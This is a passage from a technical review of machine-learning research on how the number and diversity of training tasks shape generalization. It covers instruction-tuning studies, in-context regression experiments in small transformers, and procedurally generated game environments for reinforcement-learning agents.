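| Programming | 46.8 |
| FLAN | 45.7 |
| T0's data, without what it shares with FLAN | 44.7 |

Super-NaturalInstructions supplies about 85% of the tasks in the Flan Collection, yet leaving it out lowered the score by only half a point, as much as leaving out the few reasoning datasets. This makes the log-linear curve harder to interpret, because the rise on MMLU might come largely from the other sources' tasks. A random subset of 100 tasks would contain about 15 of these, and a subset of 800 about 120. Wang and colleagues' curve doesn't have this problem, since all their tasks come from one collection, but their tests don't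 show whether the gains extend beyond that collection's format.

Google Research also found value in input inversion, its term for reversing a task as some of FLAN's templates do. Without the inverted tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score fell from 50.3 to 41.7 on MMLU but stayed at 73.8 on held-in tasks. The inverted tasks add no new source of text, so most of their value must come from asking the model to do something different with the same text. Without careful weighting of the sources, the MMLU score also fell, to 45.4.

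### More tasks or more examples

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, separated the effect of more tasks from that of more examples. They worked at the Chinese company Recurrent AI and had access to about 1,000 classification tasks from its production systems, such as recognizing a promise of a refund. They trained models of three sizes and tested them zero-shot on production tasks that they had held out:

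| Model | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The second and third columns use the same total number of examples. Spreading them over ten times as many tasks gave the smallest model another 4.8 points and the largest 0.7. More examples per task also helped, especially in the smallest model, which gained 12 points even though the number of tasks fell from 100 to 80. Wang and colleagues found no benefit beyond 64 examples per task, but they used far more tasks. Extra examples may stop helping sooner when the model trains on many tasks.

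With 800 tasks, the smallest model scored within about two points of a model 30 times its size, and Xu and colleagues concluded that model size matters little once there are enough tasks. Wang and colleagues disagree because their larger models still scored clearly higher with all 757 tasks. The two sets of tests are very different. Many of Recurrent AI's tasks ask similar questions about similar conversations, and scores near 90 leave a large model little room to do better.

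Transfer from these tasks was also limited. When Xu and colleagues held out two whole types of production task, adding tasks of other types still helped. But on public Chinese datasets, average performance did not rise steadily with the number of production tasks, and only some datasets benefited. Xu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to test tasks that resemble the training tasks.

### Proportions and categories

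*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), from Meta, merged eight collections into the largest of these early ones, with 1,991 tasks. It tested a 30-billion-parameter model on new examples of the training tasks, on new tasks from the same categories, and on tasks from new categories. The model was trained on 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tasks, with each set containing the smaller ones, and for 4,000 updates each time. Training on more tasks improved performance on both kinds of unseen task and did not change performance on the training tasks. There was no decline like the one Google Research saw in its smaller models.

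They then varied the number of categories, using the 4, 16, 64 or 93 largest. With more categories, zero-shot scores on unseen tasks improved, but scores with five worked examples were mixed and tended to fall. As in FLAN, starting with the largest categories makes the result hard to interpret, because the first four already contained 673 tasks.

In a more revealing experiment, Iyer and colleagues kept the same collection of tasks and changed only how often the model saw each source. When they drew examples in proportion to the size of each source, 71% came from Super-NaturalInstructions and 5% from FLAN. They cut the share of Super-NaturalInstructions to 25% and raised FLAN to 20% and PromptSource, the source of T0's prompts, to 45%. The zero-shot score on unseen categories in FLAN's format rose from 79.2 to 88.8. The zero-shot score on unseen categories from Super-NaturalInstructions also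 rose slightly, from 52.4 to 54.5, even though that source's share had fallen. But the score on reasoning tasks with five worked examples fell from 23.4 to 13.1.

### Variety at a fixed amount of data

Several later studies hold the amount of training data constant and change how varied the examples are. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, used an artificial task simple enough to control completely. Each instruction is a rule, such as "replace aa with bac", that the model must apply to the first match in a string. They trained a small network on one million examples and varied the number of distinct rules. With fewer than 300 rules, the model failed on new rules, however many examples of each it had seen. With more than 1,000, it applied new rules reliably.

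This looks more like a step than log-linear growth. The two findings may be compatible, since an average over 119 language tasks could rise smoothly even if the model learned each task abruptly at a different point. The models also differed in that T5 had been pretrained on a large amount of text, while the small network had no pretraining.

Another of their experiments separates the variety of rules from their number. They trained the network only on rules with a special structure, such as strings in which every character repeats several times. It failed on rules with less structure, and when the training rules were tightly restricted, adding more of the same kind did not reliably help. Mixing different kinds of structured rules helped more. So a model trained on thousands of distinct instructions can still learn a method that works only on the pattern they share, the kind of task-specific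 heuristic that more tasks are supposed to eliminate.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, made a similar comparison with agents that use software tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger one. In one series, they kept the number of examples at 12,000 and expanded the range of tools from one field, such as finance, to four. In the other, they increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000 but used only web research tasks with the same search and browsing tools. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the varied set of 12,000 beat the uniform set of 48,000, which sometimes made the model worse.

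Some of this advantage comes from coverage, because several of the benchmarks need financial or medical tools and the varied training data included other tools from those fields. Chen and colleagues also tested variety more directly. When they used only financial tools but gave each task a different selection of them, performance improved at first and soon levelled off. It kept improving when they added tools from new fields. Outcome-based training after this supervised stage added 4.6 points with one field and 5.6 with four. This is slight evidence that variety helps at least as much under reward as under supervision, although the model had already imitated varied examples before the reward stage.

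*WorkBorne* (2026) reports the same advantage from breadth for a 27-billion-parameter model. With totals of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 training attempts, drawing a few tasks from each of many source collections worked better than drawing many tasks from each of a few. More tasks per collection also helped, so the paper recommends adding new sources first and then using more tasks from each.

None of these studies has a general measure of how varied a set of tasks is. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for one by tuning the same model separately on 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each and comparing its scores on two chat benchmarks with 11 existing measures of diversity. Measures based on vocabulary correlated weakly with the scores, and others gave misleading values for data selected in particular ways. A new measure, which gives more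 credit to examples that differ more from their closest neighbours, reached a correlation of 0.97.

That figure probably overstates how well the measure would guide a choice between realistic training sets. Yang and colleagues designed the measure after studying where older ones failed on the same 53 sets. Some of those sets consist largely of duplicates, which makes the range of diversity unusually wide. The measure also doesn't account for tasks, only for how individual examples differ in meaning. That may be sensible, since research groups define a task so differently.

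### Which tasks help

A developer could not judge whether a particular task is worth adding from a measure of variety alone, even a reliable one. Siboni and Rostami (2026) examined this question in 751 training runs in *A helps B while B hurts A*. From one set of neuroscience papers, they generated eight types of task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, questions that require combining several facts, and critiques of methods. In each run, they divided 6,000 training examples equally among the chosen types and tested the model on a type it had not trained on.

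In a 32-billion-parameter model, the specific types in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a held-out type across new mixtures, while the number of types alone explained 11%. In a model from a second family, the figures were 75% and less than 1%.

Training on some types hurt performance on others. Replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on questions that combine facts. Training on all seven other types raised accuracy on those questions from 20% to only 22%, while leaving out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. Transfer also differed by direction, since training on definitions helped with these questions but training on these questions made performance on definitions worse.

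Siboni and Rostami also prove a limit on what any curve of performance against number of tasks can show. Let z_S be 1 if task S is in the mixture and 0 if not, and let d be the number of tasks in it. Write the accuracy on a held-out task as

y = μ + Σ β_S z_S + γ d,

where μ is a constant, β_S is the effect of task S, and γ is an extra benefit from each additional task, whatever it is. Since d is the sum of all the z_S, one can add any number c to every β_S and subtract c from γ without changing a single prediction. No amount of data can then separate a benefit of having more tasks from the average benefit of the tasks themselves. A rising curve such as Wang and colleagues' shows that an average added task helps. It is compatible with a minority of tasks doing harm.

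Their own experiment covers a narrow field and at most seven training types, and it scores written answers with an automatic similarity measure. The amount of data was fixed, so adding a type left fewer examples of each of the others. Results on Super-NaturalInstructions itself differ on whether the kind of task matters. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) tested six pairs of its tasks and reports that training on other tasks helped in five, with related and unrelated tasks helping almost equally. If the benefit there comes from general practice in following instructions, nearly any task will provide it, and the number of tasks is a reasonable summary of the training mix. Six pairs are few, but this would explain why random samples of the 757 tasks gave such a regular curve.

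Studies also disagree about how far such findings carry over from one model to another. Siboni and Rostami found that the same types of task helped and hurt in two model families and across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) tuned ten models on each of ten datasets and found that the effects of the training data were highly specific to the model. Those datasets differ in subject and style as well as type of task, which may account for some of the disagreement.

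When Siboni and Rostami chose tasks for their effect on one target, the selected mixtures scored on average 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than a mixture of all the tasks. A developer with a single purpose should accept that loss. For a model that has to handle whatever its users ask, a task's average effect across many possible targets is what matters, and by that standard the case for adding more tasks, and more varied ones, is considerably stronger.

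## Small transformers trained on regression: when many tasks replace memorised answers with a general method

When a language model succeeds on a new task, experimenters can't easily tell whether it has a general method or has adapted something it stored in training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose tasks so simple that both strategies can be written as formulas. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on numbers alone, starting from random parameters.

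### Two ways to predict the next number

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, the weight vector w. The model sees pairs of an input x, also eight numbers, and an output

y = w·x + noise,

where w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. After up to 15 pairs from the same task, the model receives another x and predicts its y. It has to work out the task from the pairs, without any change to its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning.

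Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors at random from a normal distribution and trained a transformer using only these. Each training sequence had new inputs and noise, so the model could memorize the vectors but not the sequences. They then tested it on newly drawn vectors. Each vector defines one task, so M is an unambiguous count of tasks, which collections of language tasks never provide.

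A model that has stored the M vectors can check how well each one fits the pairs. Let E_i be the sum of the squared errors that vector w_i makes on them, and σ² the variance of the noise. The best estimate of the hidden vector is then the weighted average

ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i = exp(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−E_j/2σ²).

We call this predictor the library. No other predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks.

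The general method is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. It finds a vector that fits the pairs, pulled slightly towards zero to allow for noise. The training vectors don't appear in the formula, so it works equally well for new ones from the same distribution.

An example with two weights shows how the predictors differ. Suppose the library holds a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The model receives the outputs for x = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1) and must predict the output for x = (1, 2). For simplicity, the outputs contain no noise, but both formulas assume σ² = 0.25.

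Suppose the hidden vector is a new one, c = (1, −1), so the outputs are 1 and −1. Vector a fits the first output and misses the second by 1, which gives E = 1. Vector b misses the outputs by 1 and 2, which gives E = 5. The weights on a and b are in the ratio exp(−2) to exp(−10), or about 3,000 to 1, so the library's estimate is almost exactly a. Ridge regression divides each output by 1.25 and estimates (0.8, −0.8).

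| Hidden vector | Correct answer | Library | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (stored) | 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| c (new) | −1 | 1.00 | −0.80 |

With more pairs, ridge regression would get closer to −1. The library would stay at 1, because it can only average the vectors it stores. But the library is more accurate on the stored task, and training contains only stored tasks. A model that only minimizes its training error should therefore end up with the library, however many tasks there are.

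### Where the model changes strategy

The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences for every number of tasks M. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, its error closely matched the library's. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, it moved away from the library and towards ridge regression, so its training error was higher than the library's. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on vectors halfway between two training vectors, where the library fails.

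The scores change smoothly with the number of tasks, but the effect of more training data changes sharply. Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and doubled, then quadrupled, the number of sequences per training step. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data made the model's predictions less like ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, it made them more like ridge regression, even though the model was seeing the same vectors more often. The crossover was in the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead. They infer that with unlimited data the model would jump from memorised answers to ridge regression at this threshold.

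A model above the threshold might simply not have trained long enough to memorise its training tasks. As a check, a smaller, four-layer model was trained for four times as long, but its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With fewer tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards the memorised solution. The turn came later as the number of tasks, M, grew. Its timing was roughly proportional to M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 39%. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this pattern broke, and the model was still approaching ridge regression after two million steps. This is good evidence against ordinary undertraining, though it can't exclude a much later turn.

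They also considered whether the model might store the vectors only approximately because it can't store so many exactly. To test this, they built a predictor that replaced each stored vector with a cloud of nearby ones, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this predictor.

The threshold depends on the model and the problem. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 regression weights, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The space of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the training vectors don't have to fill it. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the main model had no effect. Extra capacity can therefore favor memorizing, whereas Wei and colleagues suggested that for FLAN, too little capacity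 keeps a model from generalizing.

### Whether the general method lasts

A general method that appears during training can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict either from examples in the input or from memorized associations. In many runs, the models first learned to use the examples and then lost this ability, while their training error kept falling. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports the same kind of forgetting across model sizes and learning rates.

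*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks the error of a two-layer model during training in the regression experiment. With 16 to 128 tasks, the model's error on new vectors fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of a method that relies on the memorised training tasks. With 362 or more tasks, it reached the error of ridge regression and stayed there. These task counts are far below the 2¹⁴ reported by Raventós and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, noise and lengths of training. Carroll and colleagues also looked at which strategy a model ended with, rather than the direction in which more data pushed it. Neither 362 nor 2¹⁴ would therefore be a useful guide to how many tasks another model needs.

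Carroll and colleagues leave open why the forgetting stops above the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, doubt that it does stop. In runs of 100,000 steps with 256 or 512 tasks, their models moved closer to both ridge regression and the library, but approached the library faster. They present this as refuting the claim that, past the threshold, more training only moves a model towards ridge regression. Their measurements are compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, who tracked only the distance to ridge regression and found that it shrank. The two teams disagree about what would happen in a much longer run, which neither carried out.

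Later work on other artificial tasks suggests that the answer depends on whether the network can store the library. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds. Below the first, the network memorizes the chains without ever reaching the best general method. Between the two, it learns that method and later loses it. Near the second threshold, halving the remaining distance makes this loss take about four times as long. Above the second threshold, they hypothesize, the network keeps the general method indefinitely because it can't reliably encode and retrieve the chains.

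Gibson and colleagues also traced the two strategies inside the network, and found that they differ in their computation as well as in their errors. In the general strategy, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them to predict what comes next. In the library strategy, it condenses the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's probabilities from its parameters.

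Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, conclude that transformers inevitably lose the general method as data grows, unless a limit on parameters or training budget prevents it. Their model reads documents whose words are each drawn from one of D topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for K words. The general method counts the words seen so far, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on D. The topics themselves become learnable only when the training words outnumber the roughly D × K probabilities that define them. With no fitted parameters, this theory predicted when transformers would acquire and lose the general method.

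A similar count suggests that the main model of Raventós and colleagues had enough data to build the library. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the library consists of 32,768 × 8, or about 262,000, numbers, and training supplied about two billion input-output pairs, nearly 8,000 for each number. If the rule for topics applies even roughly to regression, the obstacle must lie in the network or in how it learns. A simple shortage of capacity is not an obvious explanation either, since widening the main model did not change its threshold.

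### Predicting which strategy wins

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the choice as a tradeoff between fit and complexity. After N training steps on M tasks, they write the log odds of the library against the general method as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is how much lower the library's training error is, and ΔK is how much more complex the library is. They estimate complexity by compressing a program for each predictor, together with any stored vectors, and raise the compressed size to a power β before taking the difference. They fit α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

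Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the model follows the simpler general method. The advantage in fit accumulates with every step and eventually outweighs the complexity. Adding tasks postpones the switch in two ways, because a larger library is more complex and because its predictions differ less from those of ridge regression. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

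N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that adding tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. The ratio ΔK/ΔL then quadruples, and the switch takes 16 times as long to happen. So a general method that is temporary in principle could last longer than any practical training run.

In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, including for combinations of N and M that the team had not used for fitting. The fitted penalty for complexity shrinks with width, which is consistent with their finding that wider networks memorize more. But the measure of complexity is rough, and in a few of their classification experiments the formula worked only after they multiplied the size of the general method's program by five. Carroll and colleagues reached a similar account with a different measure, an estimate of how many parameters a solution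 effectively uses.

This changes the reasoning behind premise 2 of the argument by analogy, that shared methods become more useful as the number of tasks grows. In these experiments, the general method never has lower training error than the library of memorised answers. Transformers learn the general method because it is easier to learn, and because extra tasks make the library harder to learn and less useful.

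### How many tasks, or which ones

Raventós and colleagues drew all their vectors from one distribution, so a larger set also covered the possible directions more evenly. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from their spread. They used vectors of length one, which lie on the surface of a sphere, and drew the training vectors from a cap around one point. Across 480 models, they varied the size of the cap and the number of vectors in it, from 4 to 2,048.

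With few vectors, the models failed on all new ones. With many vectors from a narrow cap, they handled new vectors inside the cap but not outside it. Once the cap extended about 120° from its center (three quarters of the surface in three dimensions), models trained on enough vectors did well across the whole sphere. Adding more vectors inside a narrow cap did not produce this wider generalization, which matches Zhang, Wang and Charton's result with string-replacement rules.

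Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random sample resembles the distribution it came from. They show mathematically that the library's formula can be split into a series of terms. The first terms depend only on the average of the training vectors and how widely they spread in each direction, and together these terms are nearly ridge regression. The later terms depend on finer details of the particular vectors. The simple learners they analyze learn the terms in order. On this view, a model that generalizes has learned only the first terms.

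A few well-chosen tasks may be enough for a network to learn the general method. For regression with three weights, Turnbull and Simon chose four task vectors that average zero and spread equally in every direction, forming the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network trained on these tasks, with only its last layer learning, solved new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorising after a billion samples. They then trained full transformers on 256 tasks each, with the same average and spread but different finer statistics. The model trained on ordinary random vectors began to memorise first. A model trained on vectors with weaker fourth-order statistics, which describe how often extreme values occur, began later. A third, trained on vectors with those statistics removed, kept the general method throughout training.

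### From regression to other kinds of training

These experiments support premise 2 more directly than the language studies, because they vary the number of tasks while keeping the amount of data fixed, and they identify what the model has learned. But they use supervised learning. Reward reinforces only what a model already succeeds at some of the time, so a model trained with reward might find another method before the general one.

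Every hidden vector also defines exactly the same kind of problem, and one short formula solves them all. Raventós and colleagues mention instruction tuning as a case where training covers only a limited sample of the tasks people care about, but point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks. Hundreds of language tasks or software environments may have no common formula. A model could then learn several methods, each for a group of similar tasks, and its average score would rise gradually with no visible threshold.

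In regression, training longer on too few tasks made models worse at new ones, even as their training error improved. If the same holds for outcome-based training, which could be tested, a model that keeps training on a fixed set of environments would eventually get worse at unfamiliar ones, and a larger set would delay the decline.

Theorists have used a similar tradeoff between fit and complexity to argue that training with reward on many tasks favors a learned optimizer, a network that searches for ways to reach a goal. The regression models provide little support for that argument, because ridge regression is a general method for making predictions, and a network that carries it out takes no actions and has no goal to reach.

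## Game-playing agents trained from scratch on thousands to millions of tasks

When a language model improves under reward, the ability may have come from pretraining. Game-playing agents trained from scratch start with random parameters, so whatever carries over to new tasks must come from their training in the game. A program generates the tasks, so experimenters can make as many as they want and hold some out for testing.

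### One game, many levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) varied the number of training levels in CoinRun, a game they designed at OpenAI. A character starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward by reaching a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. An agent can therefore earn the reward by learning to run right instead of learning to seek the coin, and a later experiment exploited this by moving the coin. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply from which an agent played about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels. The team repeated the experiment with random mazes in which the agent sees only the cells around it.

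The table gives success rates in percent, first on the training levels and then on new ones:

| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | Mazes, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
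| 64,000 | | | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

Agents trained on 100 levels of CoinRun almost mastered those levels but failed a third of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap in success rate between training and new levels below two percentage points, and the small network needed 16,000. In the mazes, getting the gap that low took 64,000 levels.

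Two of the three curves are close to log-linear. The larger network gained about 5.5 points on new CoinRun levels per doubling between 100 and 4,000 training levels, and about 4.9 per doubling in the mazes between 1,000 and 64,000. The gains then stopped because the scores were close to 100%. The small network gained about two points per doubling up to 2,000 levels and about four after that. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100, but the larger one was 17 points ahead after training on 4,000, so how much extra levels helped depended heavily on the network.

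In a harder variant of the game, with coins scattered over platforms, the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. An agent that met each level once therefore scored higher on its training levels than one that replayed the same 100 levels thousands of times. In the regression experiments, by contrast, memorised answers always gave the lowest training error.

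Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of training levels acts as a curriculum, because skills from some levels help with others. This makes sense under reward, where an agent has to succeed before it can learn what works, so variety may help it with the training tasks as well as with new ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score again rose with the number of levels once the set passed a certain size.

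They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in many older benchmarks. The agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### What can be new about a task

Each Procgen agent was tested in the one game it had learned, so the results don't show whether learning 15 games helps with a sixteenth. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, makes the difference between testing in the same game and in a new one precise. It defines a task as mainly a reward function and a set of starting states within an environment's fixed rules.

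By this definition, a new CoinRun level changes only the starting state, while the goal, controls and physics stay the same. This is a much smaller change than the new kinds of task in FLAN's tests. In instruction tuning, the closest equivalent to a new level is another film review to label. The CoinRun curve resembles the one Wang and colleagues found, but CoinRun levels are closer to examples than to tasks.

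### XLand: new goals

DeepMind's XLand also varies the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds each task from a world, a game and the other players. The world is a three-dimensional landscape with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal made of relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold", which can be negated or combined. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal in coded form along with a first-person picture. It earns a point for each time step in which the goal is true, up to 900.

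The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. Most randomly drawn tasks would have taught it little, because they were too easy or too hard. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran the current agent ten times on each proposed task, alongside a control that acted at random. They used the task for training only if the agent seldom scored highly but usually beat the control, and the control did badly. They trained several agents in parallel and gave the less successful ones slightly changed copies of the more successful ones' thresholds. Without this selection, the score that agents reached on all but their worst 10% of tasks fell by about 65%.

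Wang and colleagues could draw tasks for instruction tuning at random, without such a filter. When training with reward, a larger collection of tasks helps only if the agent can find the ones it sometimes solves.

The main test used 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks, all held out of training. The agent scored at least one point in 95% of them. Almost all the rest were impossible even for a person, for example because they required making an opponent hold something. One point out of 900 is easy to reach, but the agent's median score was also high, at 112% of a reference score based on earlier trained agents.

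Another 42 handmade tasks were often further from the training games. The agent played versions of Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag and King of the Hill competently without having trained on them. It never scored in some others:

- It had to cross a chasm by building a ramp, but fell in and got stuck. The training worlds contained no inescapable pits.
- It had to build several ramps in succession to climb several floors.
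- It had to lead a player who was following it onto a particular floor. It didn't experiment with how the other player would respond.

The agent learned an easy version of the last task with half an hour of further training. On a selection of the handmade tasks, such training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the 900 points. An agent trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. XLand training therefore also made new tasks faster to learn. But Stooke and colleagues did not vary the number of games, so it is unclear how many of the 700,000 were necessary.

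### AdA: new rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that differ from game to game. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent, called AdA, has to discover them. It gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between trials while the world resets. AdA also observes its reward from the previous step, which the 2021 agent did not.

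The full pool contained 25 billion tasks, from 50,000 worlds times 500,000 games. The team tried two ways of choosing among them. One resembled the filter of Stooke and colleagues, with a control that took no actions. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's predictions of future reward were least accurate. Both worked much better than drawing tasks at random, and the archive worked best.

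AdA was tested on 1,000 generated tasks, whose world layouts and games did not appear in training, and on 58 handmade tasks. It improved with more trials on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the 30 single-player handmade tasks, its median score rose with practice about as fast as that of 100 human players. It also solved a delicate task that the human players could not, which involved combining eight objects on a plateau. They probably failed because the controls made the task hard for them.

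The agent failed a task called Spacer Tool, which people could solve. The player has to bring two objects together without lifting or touching them, which destroys them, so it has to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in the training games.

#### What the larger pool added

Bauer and colleagues compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, particularly those where agents did worst, and a larger network benefited more from the extra tasks. This is good evidence that task variety helps under reward. But the team tested no sizes between the two pools, which are about seven doublings apart, so the comparison can't show whether scores rise log-linearly with the number of tasks.

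The size of the pools is also a poor guide to how many tasks the agents practised. In this comparison, training lasted 25 billion steps, and agents ran each selected task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps. They could therefore have practised at most about 11 million tasks, a small part of either pool, and would seldom have met the same task twice. They would have met the same worlds and games much more often, up to 2,800 times per world in the smaller pool and 220 in the larger one. The benefit of the larger pool probably came from its greater variety of worlds and games rather than from the number of combinations.

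Another experiment supports this reading. Bauer and colleagues replaced the 4,000 worlds with one empty room and 5,000 arrangements of objects, which kept the number of tasks about the same. In the empty room, performance fell when the network grew beyond 42 million parameters (not counting its visual and other outer parts). With varied worlds, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups of agents imitated different teachers at the start of training and took different tests.

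### Kinetix: one goal in many machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach to XLand, with one goal for every task. It generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. Depending on how the parts fit together, this can mean walking, grasping, landing a spacecraft or playing pinball.

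Many random puzzles are trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues select training levels by their learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when it solves half. It is also the variance of a score that is either 0 or 1, the same spread in scores that DeepSeek's algorithm needs.

The test consisted of 74 handmade levels, and the team trained and tested separately on small, medium and large levels. After five billion steps, the agent solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones zero-shot. It improved slowly and unevenly on large levels, possibly because a greater share of large random levels is impossible, which leaves less useful practice. When trained further on individual hard levels, the agent learned much faster than a new agent and solved some on which new agents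 made no progress.

The handmade levels look very different from random ones, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. The agent observes the whole scene, and Matthews and colleagues note that one policy could in theory solve every level optimally. This makes Kinetix closer to the regression experiments, where one formula fits all tasks, than to a collection of language tasks. The paper reports no comparison of agents trained on different numbers of levels.

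### Is trial and error a form of steering?

Stooke and colleagues describe their agent as generally capable because it experiments, uses simple tools, switches between options and cooperates. They use "general" to mean useful in many tasks without being optimal in any particular one, and they call these behaviours heuristic.

In one case, the agent had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them, and stopped after about 50 seconds, when the arrangement happened to be right. The researchers suggest that the agent falls back on this when it doesn't know what to do. Shuffling objects until the goal is met is more general than a task-specific heuristic, since it can work for any goal the agent recognizes, but it doesn't require the agent to know which action will bring the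 goal closer.

Another case looks more like planning. The agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation it had never met in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues can't tell whether the agent was trying to make a ramp or just moving objects around. Either way, it was resourceful to use the slab once it had landed well. The failures at the chasm and on several floors suggest that the agent could not reliably build a ramp on purpose, although those tasks are also harder to carry out.

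A more controlled test changed the goal partway through an episode, in 500 tasks with simple goals and motionless co-players. Goals had never changed mid-episode during training, yet the agent did almost as well as when its memory was reset and it started with the new goal. This rules out a fixed routine chosen at the start of the episode, but because each new goal was of a familiar kind, it doesn't show that the agent can find unfamiliar ways to reach a goal.

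Some of these abilities did not come from reward alone. The network has a component that estimates the value of each option in a goal and switches to a better one, so option switching was partly built in. The network also learned from correct labels to predict whether each relation in its goal currently holds. That may explain how the agent could stop moving the cubes at the right time without observing its reward.

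AdA provides better evidence of steering, because it adjusts how it pursues an outcome under rules it has never encountered. In one handmade task, it has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tries combinations, sometimes reaching a dead end, and in later trials it goes more directly to the combination that worked.

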